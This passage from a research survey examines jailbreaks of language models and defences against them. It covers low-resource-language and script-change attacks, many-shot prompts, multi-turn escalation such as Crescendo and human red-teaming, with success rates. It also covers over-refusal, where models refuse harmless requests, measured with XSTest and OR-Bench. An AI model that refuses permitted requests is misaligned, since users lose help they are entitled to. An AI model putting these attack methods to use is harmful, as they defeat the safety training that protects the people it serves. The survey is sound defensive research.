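A shared mechanism helps only if a harmful request activates it. Wang and colleagues found that the models' representations of harmful and harmless requests formed clearly separate groups in English but less distinct ones in other languages. The harmful requests that the models answered lay between the two groups. Shifting the representations of these requests towards those of refused requests made the models refuse nearly all of them.

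They measured the separation with the silhouette score. For each request, let $a$ be its average distance to requests of the same kind and $b$ its average distance to requests of the other kind. The score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

averaged over all requests. It approaches 1 for tight groups that are far apart and falls to about 0 when the groups overlap.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful requests answered (%) | Llama 3.1 8B, separation | Gemma 2 9B, harmful requests answered (%) | Gemma 2 9B, separation |
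|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5 | 0.22 | 1.4 | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 0.23 | 3.1 | 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 0.24 | 4.5 | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 0.32 | 56.6 | 0.23 |

Gemma's results fit the explanation well, since compliance rises as separation falls. But Llama answers 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German, even though its representations separate Yoruba requests better than German ones. Poor separation therefore can't be the whole reason for the failures in Yoruba.

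Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) offer another explanation in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones. In those six languages, they refused only 9.8% of harmless requests. The researchers then computed a harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages and scored every request by how far its representation pointed in that direction.

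In most languages, including some where the model rarely refused, a randomly chosen harmful request had more than an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The network therefore still carried information about harm. But harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower scores overall, so fewer scored high enough for the model to refuse.

This is compatible with low silhouette scores, which depend on every direction in the representation. Suppose two harmful requests sit at $(3,10)$ and $(3,-10)$, and two harmless ones at $(0,10)$ and $(0,-10)$. The first coordinate perfectly separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones, but the silhouette score is about −0.42 because each request is 20 units from the other request in its pair and only about 12 on average from the requests in the other pair.

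*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. It found that at every layer, the direction associated with refusing was almost perpendicular to the direction associated with detecting harm. This fits the earlier evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

### What this means for contrastive training

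Contrastive training on English examples can strengthen the shared refusal mechanism, but it doesn't directly train the boundary that triggers it in other languages. Whether the stronger mechanism helps depends on how the boundary fails. In the invented example below, the model refuses any request with a harmfulness score above 6, and English training doubles the scores in every language.

| Language | Harmful request, before → after | Harmless request, before → after |
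|---|---|---|
| English | 10 → 20 | 2 → 4 |
| Language with low scores | 4 → 8 | 1 → 2 |
| Language with blurred scores | 4 → 8 | 3.5 → 7 |

Training fixes the model's refusals in the language with low scores, because only the harmful request crosses the threshold. In the language with blurred scores, the model now refuses both the harmful and the harmless request. Neither a loss computed on English text nor an attack success rate would distinguish these cases. This is a reason for caution about translation tests such as those of circuit breaking, which kept the attack success rate on Llama 3 8B at 5% or less in six languages. Such tests also need harmless requests in the same languages to show that the model can tell the two kinds apart. Training could also rely on some feature of English wording, in which case scores in other languages might not change.

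Aziz and colleagues tried to correct the low scores without retraining the network. They built a small classifier from the high-resource languages and adjusted its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. They then strengthened the harmfulness signal for requests classified as harmful and weakened it for the rest. The gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points. For Qwen and Gemma, a threshold set only on high-resource languages also helped. Some harmful requests still got answers after the correction, so low scores don't explain every failure.

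### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the study by Wang and colleagues, and the exception to their main result. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated their experiments with three more languages on Qwen 2.5 14B.

| Language | Harmful requests answered (%) | Answered after adding the English refusal direction (%) | Separation |
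|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | | 0.36 |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Yoruba | 61.5 | | 0.09 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 41 | 0.05 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 43 | 0.07 |

The English direction nearly eliminated compliance in Belarusian and roughly halved it in Bashkir and Tajik. Separation tracked compliance closely, as it did in Gemma. Ivanova then computed directions from the other languages. The Belarusian direction affected refusals in all four languages tested, but the Bashkir and Tajik directions were much weaker and had no clear effect even in their own languages. If a model almost never refuses in Tajik, there may be too few refusals to compute a direction from.

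Ivanova concludes that directions from badly protected languages don't reliably affect refusals in any language. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because intervening on the Tajik direction changed the compliance rate in Belarusian by 47 percentage points. Directions seem to be universal to varying degrees. The Bashkir direction was perpendicular to the English one at the layer Ivanova used, but the two were more similar several layers later, so a study of a single layer could miss a shared signal.

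The experiment covers one model. Ivanova, who is not a native speaker of the three languages tested, checked the machine translations using Russian, Turkish and Farsi. The check was weakest for Bashkir. Some of the requests the model complied with may therefore have lost their harmful meaning in translation.

Literal translations may also miss how people express harm in a particular culture. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared literal translations with prompts adapted to local culture. Within a language, the two had similar representations, but both were only weakly connected to the representations associated with safety in English. The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't establish that this weak connection causes safety failures.

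### Training in English alone

In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for the shared mechanism in individual neurons. They identified neurons that contribute to refusals but matter less for ordinary answers, then linked those in neighbouring layers that were active together or influenced one another. They call the resulting chains safety pathways. English shares some pathways with each of the other languages tested, and languages that share more of them with English tend to be better protected.

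Their method trains the model to imitate safe replies while changing only the weights on the English pathways, less than 1% of the total. This tests whether strengthening the mechanism used for English is enough, though it is not contrastive training, because the loss doesn't penalise unsafe replies. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over several languages. AdvBench-x is a translated version of AdvBench.

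| Model and training data | AdvBench-x | MultiJail |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, untrained | 3.8 | 12.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, English only | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, English and other languages | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 22.8 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, English only | 5.9 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, English and other languages | 1.8 | 8.3 |

Safety training in English also worked well in other languages for Gemma, which was already fairly safe in them. In Qwen3, it cut the success rate of AdvBench-x requests by about three quarters, but 23.4% of MultiJail requests still succeeded. It isn't clear whether English training made Qwen3 worse on MultiJail, because the paper reports a rate of 15.2% for the untrained model in this comparison and 28.1% in another that covers more languages. Adding translated examples helped both models on both tests, and it helped Qwen3 far more on MultiJail.

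The added examples may also protect languages that they don't include. Miao and colleagues retrained Gemma five times, leaving out a different language each time (Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans, Hungarian or Nepali). On MultiJail, the average rate in the missing language fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. The rate fell from 10.2% to 1.9% for Korean, but only from 13.0% to 7.3% for Bengali. The researchers ran this test on Gemma, where even English-only training had transferred well, so it doesn't show how Qwen3 would do.

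The study also compared its method with DPO, whose effects varied widely across languages. On Llama 3.1 8B, DPO cut MultiJail's success rate from 20.3% to 3.2% in Chinese but barely changed it in Swahili, from 37.8% to 37.1%. On AdvBench-x, however, DPO cut the Swahili rate from 48.6% to 18.2%, so a contrastive loss can improve refusals in a low-resource language on one set of requests but not on another.

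### The Minionese benchmark

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, July 2026) compares four ways of changing a request's language: ordinary translation, a mixture of English and another language, a different script, and repeated machine translation. The researchers took 385 AdvBench requests, wrote a harmless counterpart to each with the same structure and similar length, and put both into 18 languages using these methods. They tested small open models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B), so the results may not apply to today's leading commercial systems.

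Attacks on Llama that used ordinary translation succeeded about 8% of the time on average in five high-resource languages, but 97% of the time in Zulu and 100% in Yoruba. On Aya, the success rate for Korean was 14% with ordinary translation, 51% with repeated translation and 98% in a different script. Changing the script instead lowered the rate to nearly zero in some languages already written in the Latin alphabet. Mixed-language requests succeeded fairly often at every resource level.

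These rates count any coherent answer that the judge didn't classify as a refusal, whether or not it contained useful harmful information. That probably matters a lot in low-resource languages. Zou and colleagues, whose judge looked for harmful content, recorded a rate of only 4.6% in Zulu for the original Llama 3 8B. The model version and the requests also differ, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 4.6% and 97%. Ivanova's results show a smaller difference of the same kind. Qwen complied with about 24% of the harmful requests in Belarusian, but only 16% of the requests counted as successful attacks.

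A low rate can also be misleading. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026), a study of derogatory speech in Bangla, found that models sometimes seemed to resist text with altered spelling because their tokenizers had split the words badly. The same may have happened with the unfamiliar scripts in Minionese. GPT-3.5 Turbo likewise resisted Base64 requests mainly because it couldn't decode them.

### Missing safety training or weaker understanding

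The failures could come from a lack of safety training in a language or from the model's limited ability in that language. Good evidence supports both causes, and which one matters more seems to depend on how much of the language the model has learned.

Ifebi and colleagues trained classifiers to detect harm from the models' representations. For the three better-resourced groups of languages, the classifiers worked well even where the models often complied, which suggests that the information was in the representations but didn't lead the models to refuse. For Yoruba and Zulu, the classifiers were close to chance in the later layers. Aziz and colleagues had found harm easier to detect in low-resource languages, including Yoruba, but they measured it in a middle layer. Their harmless requests also came from a general collection of instructions and could differ from the harmful ones in topic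 and style, which made their test easier than one using the matched pairs in Minionese.

In 2023, GPT-4 also clearly misunderstood some requests. About two thirds of its responses in Hmong and Guarani were neither refusals nor useful answers. One kind of error was to mistake a request for a computer script for one about a play script. But a model that gives specific, relevant instructions in Zulu has evidently understood the request. Weak understanding can't explain its failure to refuse, unless recognising harm takes a better grasp of the language than answering does.

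In the Bangla study, explicit reasoning greatly improved the models' understanding of derogatory speech, but it also made them repeat more of the offensive words. A model that understands offensive language better therefore won't necessarily avoid repeating it.

Safety training in the weaker language is a more direct test, and it has produced conflicting results. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, trained the base version of Llama 2 7B to imitate safe replies in ten languages. The harmful share of its relevant answers fell from 77.4% to 57.4% in high-resource languages but only from 80.4% to 70.6% in low-resource ones. Training on a single low-resource language didn't help even in that language. Shen and colleagues blame the lack of low-resource text in the model's original training. Fewer than 30% of the trained model's answers in low-resource languages were relevant,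 so it was barely usable in those languages.

Miao and colleagues got a very different result with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model. After training that included translated safety examples, its attack success rate on AdvBench-x fell from 48.6% to 1.4% in Swahili and from 40.1% to 2.1% in Bengali. The most likely explanation is that safety examples in a language work well if the model is already proficient in that language and do little otherwise. This is only a plausible guess, however, because the two studies used different methods and mostly different languages.

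Researchers could separate the two causes by training four copies of the same model. One would get extra harmless text in, say, Yoruba, the second safety examples in Yoruba, the third both, and the fourth neither. If missing safety training is the problem, the safety examples should be enough. If weak understanding is the problem, the harmless text should increase refusals by itself. If the model needs both, only the third copy should improve much.

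The researchers should check separately that each copy understands the test requests, for instance by asking it to translate them. They should also include matched harmless requests and use a judge that distinguishes harmful answers from confused ones. The copies without extra Yoruba text should get the same amount of harmless English text, because earlier work cited by Ifebi and colleagues found that training on harmless data in a new language can itself weaken refusals. Without that control, a model could understand Yoruba better and still refuse less, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that understanding doesn't matter.

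## Many-shot prompts and long conversations

Translation changes the harmful request, but an attacker can also leave the request in plain English and change what comes before it. A many-shot prompt puts an invented dialogue full of harmful answers before the request, while a multi-turn attack makes the request after a real conversation with the model.

Both attacks rely on abilities that users want, namely learning a new task from examples in the prompt (in-context learning) and following a conversation. Developers have to block the harmful uses without removing either ability.

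### The many-shot power law

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) tested prompts with up to several hundred examples on leading models of the time. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. In a test of malevolent personality traits, about 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B adopt the harmful behaviour. Some prompts ran to nearly 70,000 tokens, and the success rate still had not levelled off.

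They also measured the probability $P$ that a model gave to a particular harmful answer, which can rise long before the model stops refusing. With $n$ examples in the prompt, the average over many requests followed a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P]=Cn^{-\alpha}+K.$$

The left-hand side is large when the harmful answer is unlikely. $C$ sets how large it is when there are few examples, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly it falls as the attacker adds more. It never drops below $K$. If $K$ is zero, the relationship is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, where $C$ determines the intercept and $\alpha$ the slope.

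Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, $K$ is zero, $C$ is 8, and the harmful answer is a single word. With 16 examples, the formula gives $8/\sqrt{16}=2$, so the answer has a probability of $e^{-2}$, or about 14%. If safety training doubles $C$ to 16, the attacker needs 64 examples to reach the same probability, because $16/\sqrt{64}$ is also 2. In general, multiplying $C$ by $r$ multiplies the number of examples needed by $r^{1/\alpha}$. The table compares this with the effect of changing the exponent.

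| Model | $C$ | $\alpha$ | Examples needed for 14% | Examples needed for 37% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8 | 0.5 | 16 | 64 |
| Intercept doubled | 16 | 0.5 | 64 | 256 |
| Exponent halved | 8 | 0.25 | 256 | 4,096 |
| Exponent reduced to zero | 8 | 0 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

Raising the intercept therefore increases the number of examples an attack needs but doesn't stop it. That may be enough if the model accepts only short prompts, but an attacker can reduce the number needed by adding another jailbreak. When Anil and colleagues combined many-shot prompts with a request that the model begin its answer agreeably, harmful answers became more likely at every prompt length.

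Ordinary safety training, whether supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, only raised the intercept and did not noticeably change $K$. The researchers then trained models on the attack itself, using prompts with up to ten harmful examples, and tested them with up to 30. The intercept rose again, but the exponent stayed almost the same. The models had seen this kind of attack in training but failed to generalize to a longer version of it. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also had larger exponents, which suggested that the problem would grow with scale.

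Adding a warning before and after the prompt worked much better, cutting the success rate of a 205-example attack from 61% to 2%. However, the researchers did not check how the warnings affected harmless requests.

### Attempts to change the exponent

In a later experiment, Ackerman and Panickssery (*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, 2025) did flatten the slope through training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks in which an assistant gave harmful answers or insulted the user 8 to 65 times before giving an appropriate final reply. The rest were ordinary conversations and number puzzles, included to preserve the model's normal behaviour.

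In tests with up to 48 examples in the prompt, attacks that aimed to make the model insult the user succeeded about 97% of the time before training and 2% after. For harmful questions from the source used in training, the success rate fell from 45% to 2%. For questions from two sources not used in training, it fell from 29% to 1% and from 22% to 4%, and adding examples no longer made harmful answers more likely.

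The trained model refused fewer harmless requests than the original model in a test of over-refusal, so the improvement did not come from refusing more. It could also still learn a new task from examples. However, its style in long, ordinary conversations changed, and two judge models rated the original model's replies as better in direct comparisons.

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their success partly to the formatting of their training prompts. A company can remove the special markers that separate a user's messages from the assistant's, so an attacker may invent replacements. Half the many-shot training examples used invented markers, and without these the training did not generalize beyond its own data.

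The length of the training prompts may matter just as much. Anil and colleagues tested prompts three times as long as any in their targeted training, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery tested no prompts with more examples than the training included. Ackerman and Panickssery's flat slopes show that training can remove the effect of extra examples within the trained range, but not that it would still do so with hundreds more.

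Their own projection gives some reason for doubt. On the harmful questions from the training source, the slope flattened but did not disappear, and they estimated that jailbreaks would begin at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They considered this too long for the model, whose limit they put at 8,192 tokens, but Llama 3.1 accepts up to 128,000.

### Many-shot attacks on newer models

Meta had already trained Llama 3 to respond safely after unsafe examples. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that this neutralised even attacks with 256 examples. However, Ackerman and Panickssery measured a 45% success rate on the original Llama 3.1 8B with only 48 examples, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. Meta's test may have been easier to pass, because its final prompt was unrelated to the earlier messages. Anil and colleagues had found that examples from one narrow topic often failed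 to elicit harmful answers on another.

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares many-shot prompts with two automated conversation attacks, Crescendo, which starts with harmless questions and gradually escalates, and X-Teaming, which adapts its messages to the model's replies. The MUSE defence applies DPO to conversations. The table gives attack success rates in percent on HarmBench requests.

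| Model | Many-shot | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5 | 77.0 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with MUSE | 25.0 | 31.0 | 24.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.5 | 48.8 | 42.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B with MUSE | 14.5 | 18.5 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 46.0 | 89.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | 57.0 | 36.4 |

The paper gives conflicting numbers of examples for the many-shot tests, ranging from 32 to 256, so the first column is less certain than the others. That column still suggests that developers of large commercial models had made many-shot prompts much less effective by 2025. In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 10.7% of requests with 256 examples and DeepSeek-V3 failed on 12.1%, and longer prompts still succeeded more often than shorter ones. These results don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would fare.

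Contrastive training on conversations also reduced the success of many-shot prompts on both small models by about 60%. But it raised the share of harmless XSTest requests that Llama refused from 9% to 28%.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were far better at resisting many-shot prompts than the conversation attacks. A defence can evidently handle a prompt full of harmful examples and still fail when the attacker approaches the subject over several messages.

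### Human testers and four defences

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study from the data company Scale AI, reports the most informative test of conversations. Experienced human testers tried 240 HarmBench requests through a chat window. Each attempt lasted at most 30 minutes, and up to three people could try the same request independently. Reviewers checked the successes, and GPT-4o then filtered out any it did not also judge harmful.

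The testers attacked four defences, all built on Llama 3 8B: circuit breaking, latent adversarial training, DeRTa and Cygnet. Latent adversarial training disturbs the network's representations during training and teaches the model to stay safe anyway. DeRTa, like the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues, trains the model to refuse partway through a harmful answer. Cygnet, a closed system from the company Gray Swan, also uses circuit breaking.

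For comparison, the researchers ran six automated attacks on the three open defences and counted a request as broken if any attack succeeded. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Defence | Six automated attacks combined | Human testers |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaking | 8.3 | 51.7 |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0 | 75.4 |
| DeRTa | 68.3 | 87.9 |
| Cygnet | 0.0 (reported by its developers) | 70.4 |

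Human attackers had success rates 20 to 65 percentage points higher than the combined automated attacks on the open defences. Their successful attempts took about 13 to 17 minutes on average. DeRTa's poor result fits the earlier finding that recovery training barely helped in long conversations.

Li, Han and colleagues warn against comparing Cygnet's two figures directly, because they did not run the automated attacks on it and its developers may have used a different system prompt. They also caution that human and automated attackers worked under different conditions in the other comparisons. The automated attacks were limited to one message and a fixed computing budget, though two of them had access to the model's internals. The human attackers had no such access, but they could hold a conversation and change the randomness of the replies.

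The study does not isolate the effect of conversation. About 92% of the successful HarmBench jailbreaks took more than one turn, but nobody tested how the same people would have done with a single message. Some of their advantage probably came from judgement and persistence, since people also outperformed automated search in Nasr and colleagues' contest. Still, low success rates for replayed or automated single-message attacks did not predict how well these defences would hold up against a person with half an hour. Cygnet had the best score of the four against automated attacks, yet people broke it more often than the open version of circuit breaking.

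### TRACE

One response is to train on conversations, as MUSE does. *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried to protect models against conversation attacks without training on any conversations. Its method, Trajectory Return Attribution and Contrastive Erasure, uses 400 harmful requests, each with a safe reply and a harmful one. The "trajectory" in training is the rest of a single reply, so all seven conversation attacks in the tests were of a kind absent from this training. The models' original developers may have trained against some of them, however.

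TRACE first decides which words of a safe reply matter most. It compares the original model with a copy from which the refusal direction has been removed, as in the work of Arditi and colleagues. For token $j$, the score $r_j$ is the log-probability under the original minus that under the copy. A word such as "cannot" gets a high score because the copy is much less likely to write it. The method then adds a discounted share of the scores that follow:

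$$G_j=r_j+\lambda G_{j+1}.$$

Suppose a reply begins "I cannot", the two words score 1 and 1.5, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. If we ignore later words, the total is 1.5 for "cannot" and $1+0.5\times1.5=1.75$ for "I". The word "I" gets more weight because it leads to the refusal. W-DOOR, the earlier token-weighting method, treats each word separately, so it would give more weight to "cannot".

In the harmful reply, TRACE selects the positions where the model being trained has become most likely, relative to the original model, to produce the harmful text. It penalises both the harmful token and other likely tokens at those positions, so that the model cannot just produce a close substitute. It also penalises the size of the training gradient to limit unwanted changes to the model, instead of using harmless examples as most methods do.

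The next table gives attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers replayed the hand-written conversations from the Scale AI study without changes, while Crescendo and X-Teaming adapted to each trained model.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Hand-written conversations | Crescendo | X-Teaming | Average of seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.0 | 56.0 | 91.8 | 59.9 |
| DPO | 62.0 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 58.9 |
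| W-DOOR | 64.6 | 62.0 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| TRACE | 22.8 | 31.3 | 34.0 | 27.1 |

DPO and W-DOOR barely changed the average, but TRACE more than halved it using the same 400 requests. X-Boundary did no better than DPO here, although it had helped Llama considerably when Ma and colleagues used conversations as training data.

TRACE had the lowest attack success rate for every attack on all five models tested, which ranged from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. But X-Teaming still succeeded 76.7% of the time against Qwen 3.5 9B, down from 95.0%. The paper's figures for the untrained Qwen 3.5 27B are identical to Llama's on all seven attacks, almost certainly because of a copying error, so they can't show how much that model improved.

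Some of TRACE's improvement came with extra refusals. On Llama, the share of safe XSTest requests refused rose from 5.5% to 17.2%. A gentler setting lowered this to 12.2%, close to W-DOOR's 11.8%, and TRACE's average attack success rate was then 31.3%, compared with W-DOOR's 59.3%. The researchers explored settings on Llama and compared them using the same seven attacks, so the Llama results may somewhat overstate how well TRACE works on that model.

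The token weights, which focus training on the right parts of the refusal, contributed more to the improvement than the selective penalty on harmful text. Removing the weights raised the average on Llama from 27.1% to 50.4%, while removing the penalty raised it only to 34.9%. Adding the weights to ordinary DPO cut its average from 58.9% to 41.3%.

Li, Li and colleagues also prove a bound on the expected number of unsafe replies in a conversation:

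$$\left[1-\rho\left(1-e^{2\varepsilon-\Delta}\right)\right]B+L.$$

$B$ is the sum of the original model's probabilities of writing unsafe tokens at each point the conversation reaches. A fraction $\rho$ of this risk comes from points that match a training example with the same harmful intent. Training reduced the probability of unsafe tokens in those examples by a factor of at least $e^{\Delta}$. $\varepsilon$ limits how much the probabilities can differ between an example and the matching point in a conversation, and $L$ accounts for any increase in risk at other points.

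With $\rho=0.8$, $\Delta=3$ and $L=0$, the bound is about 31% of $B$ when $\varepsilon=0.5$. It equals $B$ when $\varepsilon=1.5$, so the suppression learned in training then guarantees no reduction. The theorem specifies what must carry over from single requests to conversations, but it assumes this happens without explaining why it would.

### Learning from examples, input length and gradual steps

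Long inputs could get past a refusal boundary because the model learns from harmful examples in the prompt, because the input is longer than those in its safety training, or because the attacker moves towards the harmful request in small steps. The evidence suggests that the cause differs between attacks.

Many-shot prompts appear to work most like in-context learning. Anil and colleagues found the same power law on harmless tasks such as answering trivia questions. They also found that the content of the examples mattered, which prompt length alone would not explain. Examples about discrimination alone did not make Claude 2.0 help with deception, but a varied set that excluded deception worked as well as examples of deception.

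Chen and colleagues found a matching change inside Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. With one harmful example before it, a harmful request had a representation similar to those of other harmful requests. As they added examples, it moved steadily towards the harmless group, and by 16 it had crossed over. They explain this by treating the examples as a brief period of fine-tuning on harmful data, which shifts the representation by roughly

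$$-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the effect of a training step on example $i$, and $\eta$ is the step size. But dividing by $N$ makes this an average. If the examples all have similar effects, 16 of them shift the representation no further than one does, unless $\eta$ also grows. The measured drift is good evidence of a cumulative effect, but the formula does not explain it.

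Their defence, which inserts a single example of a refusal, also shows that order matters, which it would not if the examples were simply averaged. The refusal cut the success rate of many-shot attacks on Llama from 63.5% to 4.2% when it was placed after the attacker's request, but only to 58.0% when it was placed at the start of the prompt.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. The attacks' success rate depended mainly on the prompt's total length, whether it was filled with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples. On the Llama models, harmless examples and even meaningless text often worked as well as harmful examples. The success rate typically peaked at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length.

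However, most of these prompts also included an instruction meant to weaken refusals. With an ordinary safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length. Length alone therefore explains less than the main results suggest, though it may make another jailbreak more effective. *LongSafety* (2025) describes cases in which Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B followed a harmful instruction at the start of a long text but responded safely when it came at the end. The models may have attended too little to a request thousands of tokens back.

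A comparison by Kim and colleagues suggests that what safety training covers also matters. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, harmful examples weakened safety but harmless ones did not. The chat version resisted harmful examples better but was more vulnerable after harmless ones. This is the pattern to expect if Meta's safety training covered long harmful dialogues but neglected long harmless inputs, although chat training also changes many other things.

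A gradual shift over several turns is a more plausible explanation for the human jailbreaks than long inputs or repeated harmful examples, because the conversations are short. The Scale AI dataset contains 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations, or between five and six per conversation. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers that separated harmful from harmless single-turn exchanges with over 99% accuracy, both in an original Llama model and in one with circuit breaking. In Crescendo conversations, the representations moved towards the harmless side, and the models could represent even the final harmful answer as benign. When the researchers passed in only the last turn, its representations formed a distinct cluster, so the earlier turns had changed how the model represented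 the request.

They conclude that circuit breaking trained on single turns does not transfer to these attacks. That is a little too strong, since circuit breaking did reduce the success of replayed conversations in tests by Zhao and colleagues. TRACE, also trained only on single turns, more than halved the average success rate of conversation attacks on Llama. The lack of conversations in the training data therefore can't be the whole reason that other defences fail against such attacks.

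## Whether the boundary is sharper or the model only refuses more

TRACE and MUSE each protected Llama 3.1 8B against conversation attacks, but also made it refuse more harmless requests. An attack success rate doesn't show how much of the protection came from those extra refusals. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that refuses everything as "perfectly harmless but also completely useless". The milder and more common problem is over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

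### How researchers measure over-refusal

XSTest contains 250 harmless questions that share vocabulary with harmful ones. For example, Llama 2 70B Chat refused to say where to buy a can of coke because it took the question to be about drugs. The test also has 200 harmful questions, most of them made by changing a few words of a harmless one, so that killing a Python process becomes killing a person. A model therefore can't do well on both sets by answering everything or refusing everything. In 2023, Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the harmless questions, and GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to models being too sensitive to particular words.

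By 2024 XSTest had become too easy for the best models. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automatically generated a harder test, *OR-Bench*. A model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful requests and rewrote each into several harmless ones. Three other models then voted on whether the results were safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, including one about making a realistic prop knife for a play. A hard subset contains about 1,000 prompts that several leading models of the time refused, and 600 harmful prompts serve as a check.

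In a study of 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This correlation doesn't mean the trade-off is unavoidable, and newer models tended to refuse fewer harmless prompts than their predecessors.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) ran several older over-refusal tests on six commercial models and found the classic ones close to saturated, so they are now of little use for assessing leading models. But models still over-refuse in specialised fields. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time on biology research prompts classed as benign, although there were only 12 such prompts, each tried five times.

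Tests of ordinary ability cannot replace tests of over-refusal such as XSTest. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two defences that add protective text to the prompt, on models that generate text by diffusion rather than one token at a time. With either defence, the models refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding tasks, but the defences raised the refusal rate on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points.

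### A shifted boundary and a sharper one

Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 disguised harmful requests and 10 of 100 harmless requests in the same disguise. The table uses invented numbers to show two possible results of further training.

| Result of training | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted boundary | 90 | 50 |
| Sharper boundary | 90 | 10 |

The attack success rate falls from 50% to 10% whether the boundary shifts or sharpens, but the model becomes better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones only if the boundary sharpens. If the boundary shifts, the model has only become more cautious.

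Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics, offers a way to separate the two effects. Imagine again that the model refuses any request whose harm score exceeds a threshold. If the scores for harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between the curves' centres, in standard deviations, is

$$d'=\Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F),$$

where $H$ is the share of harmful requests refused and $F$ is the share of harmless ones refused. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 0.1 becomes −1.28, 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. The original model has a $d'$ of 1.28. So does the model with the shifted boundary, because lowering the threshold doesn't move the curves. The sharper boundary doubles $d'$ to 2.56.

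*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure, the harm gap, $H-F$. In the example it is 40 points for the original model, 40 for the shifted boundary and 80 for the sharper one. The harm gap is easier to read, but it can change when only the threshold moves. Lowering the threshold half as far would give $H = 74\%$ and $F = 26\%$, which widens the gap to 48 points without sharpening the boundary.

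Their experiment shows that an attack score can be badly misleading. They took 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar topics, replaced the letters with lookalike characters, and told the model in a surrounding instruction that the text was encoded. The table gives refusal rates in percent.

| Model | Plain harmful | Plain harmless | Encoded harmful | Encoded harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
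| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 10 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92 | 11 | 91 | 30 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95 | 16 | 93 | 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 1 | 91 | 63 |

Llama refused nearly everything in this format, so a test with only harmful requests would rank it first. When Zhang and colleagues kept the instruction but left the letters unchanged, Llama still refused 83% of the harmless requests, so it was reacting mostly to the form of the prompt. A high refusal rate on an unfamiliar attack is therefore weak evidence that the model has detected the harm.

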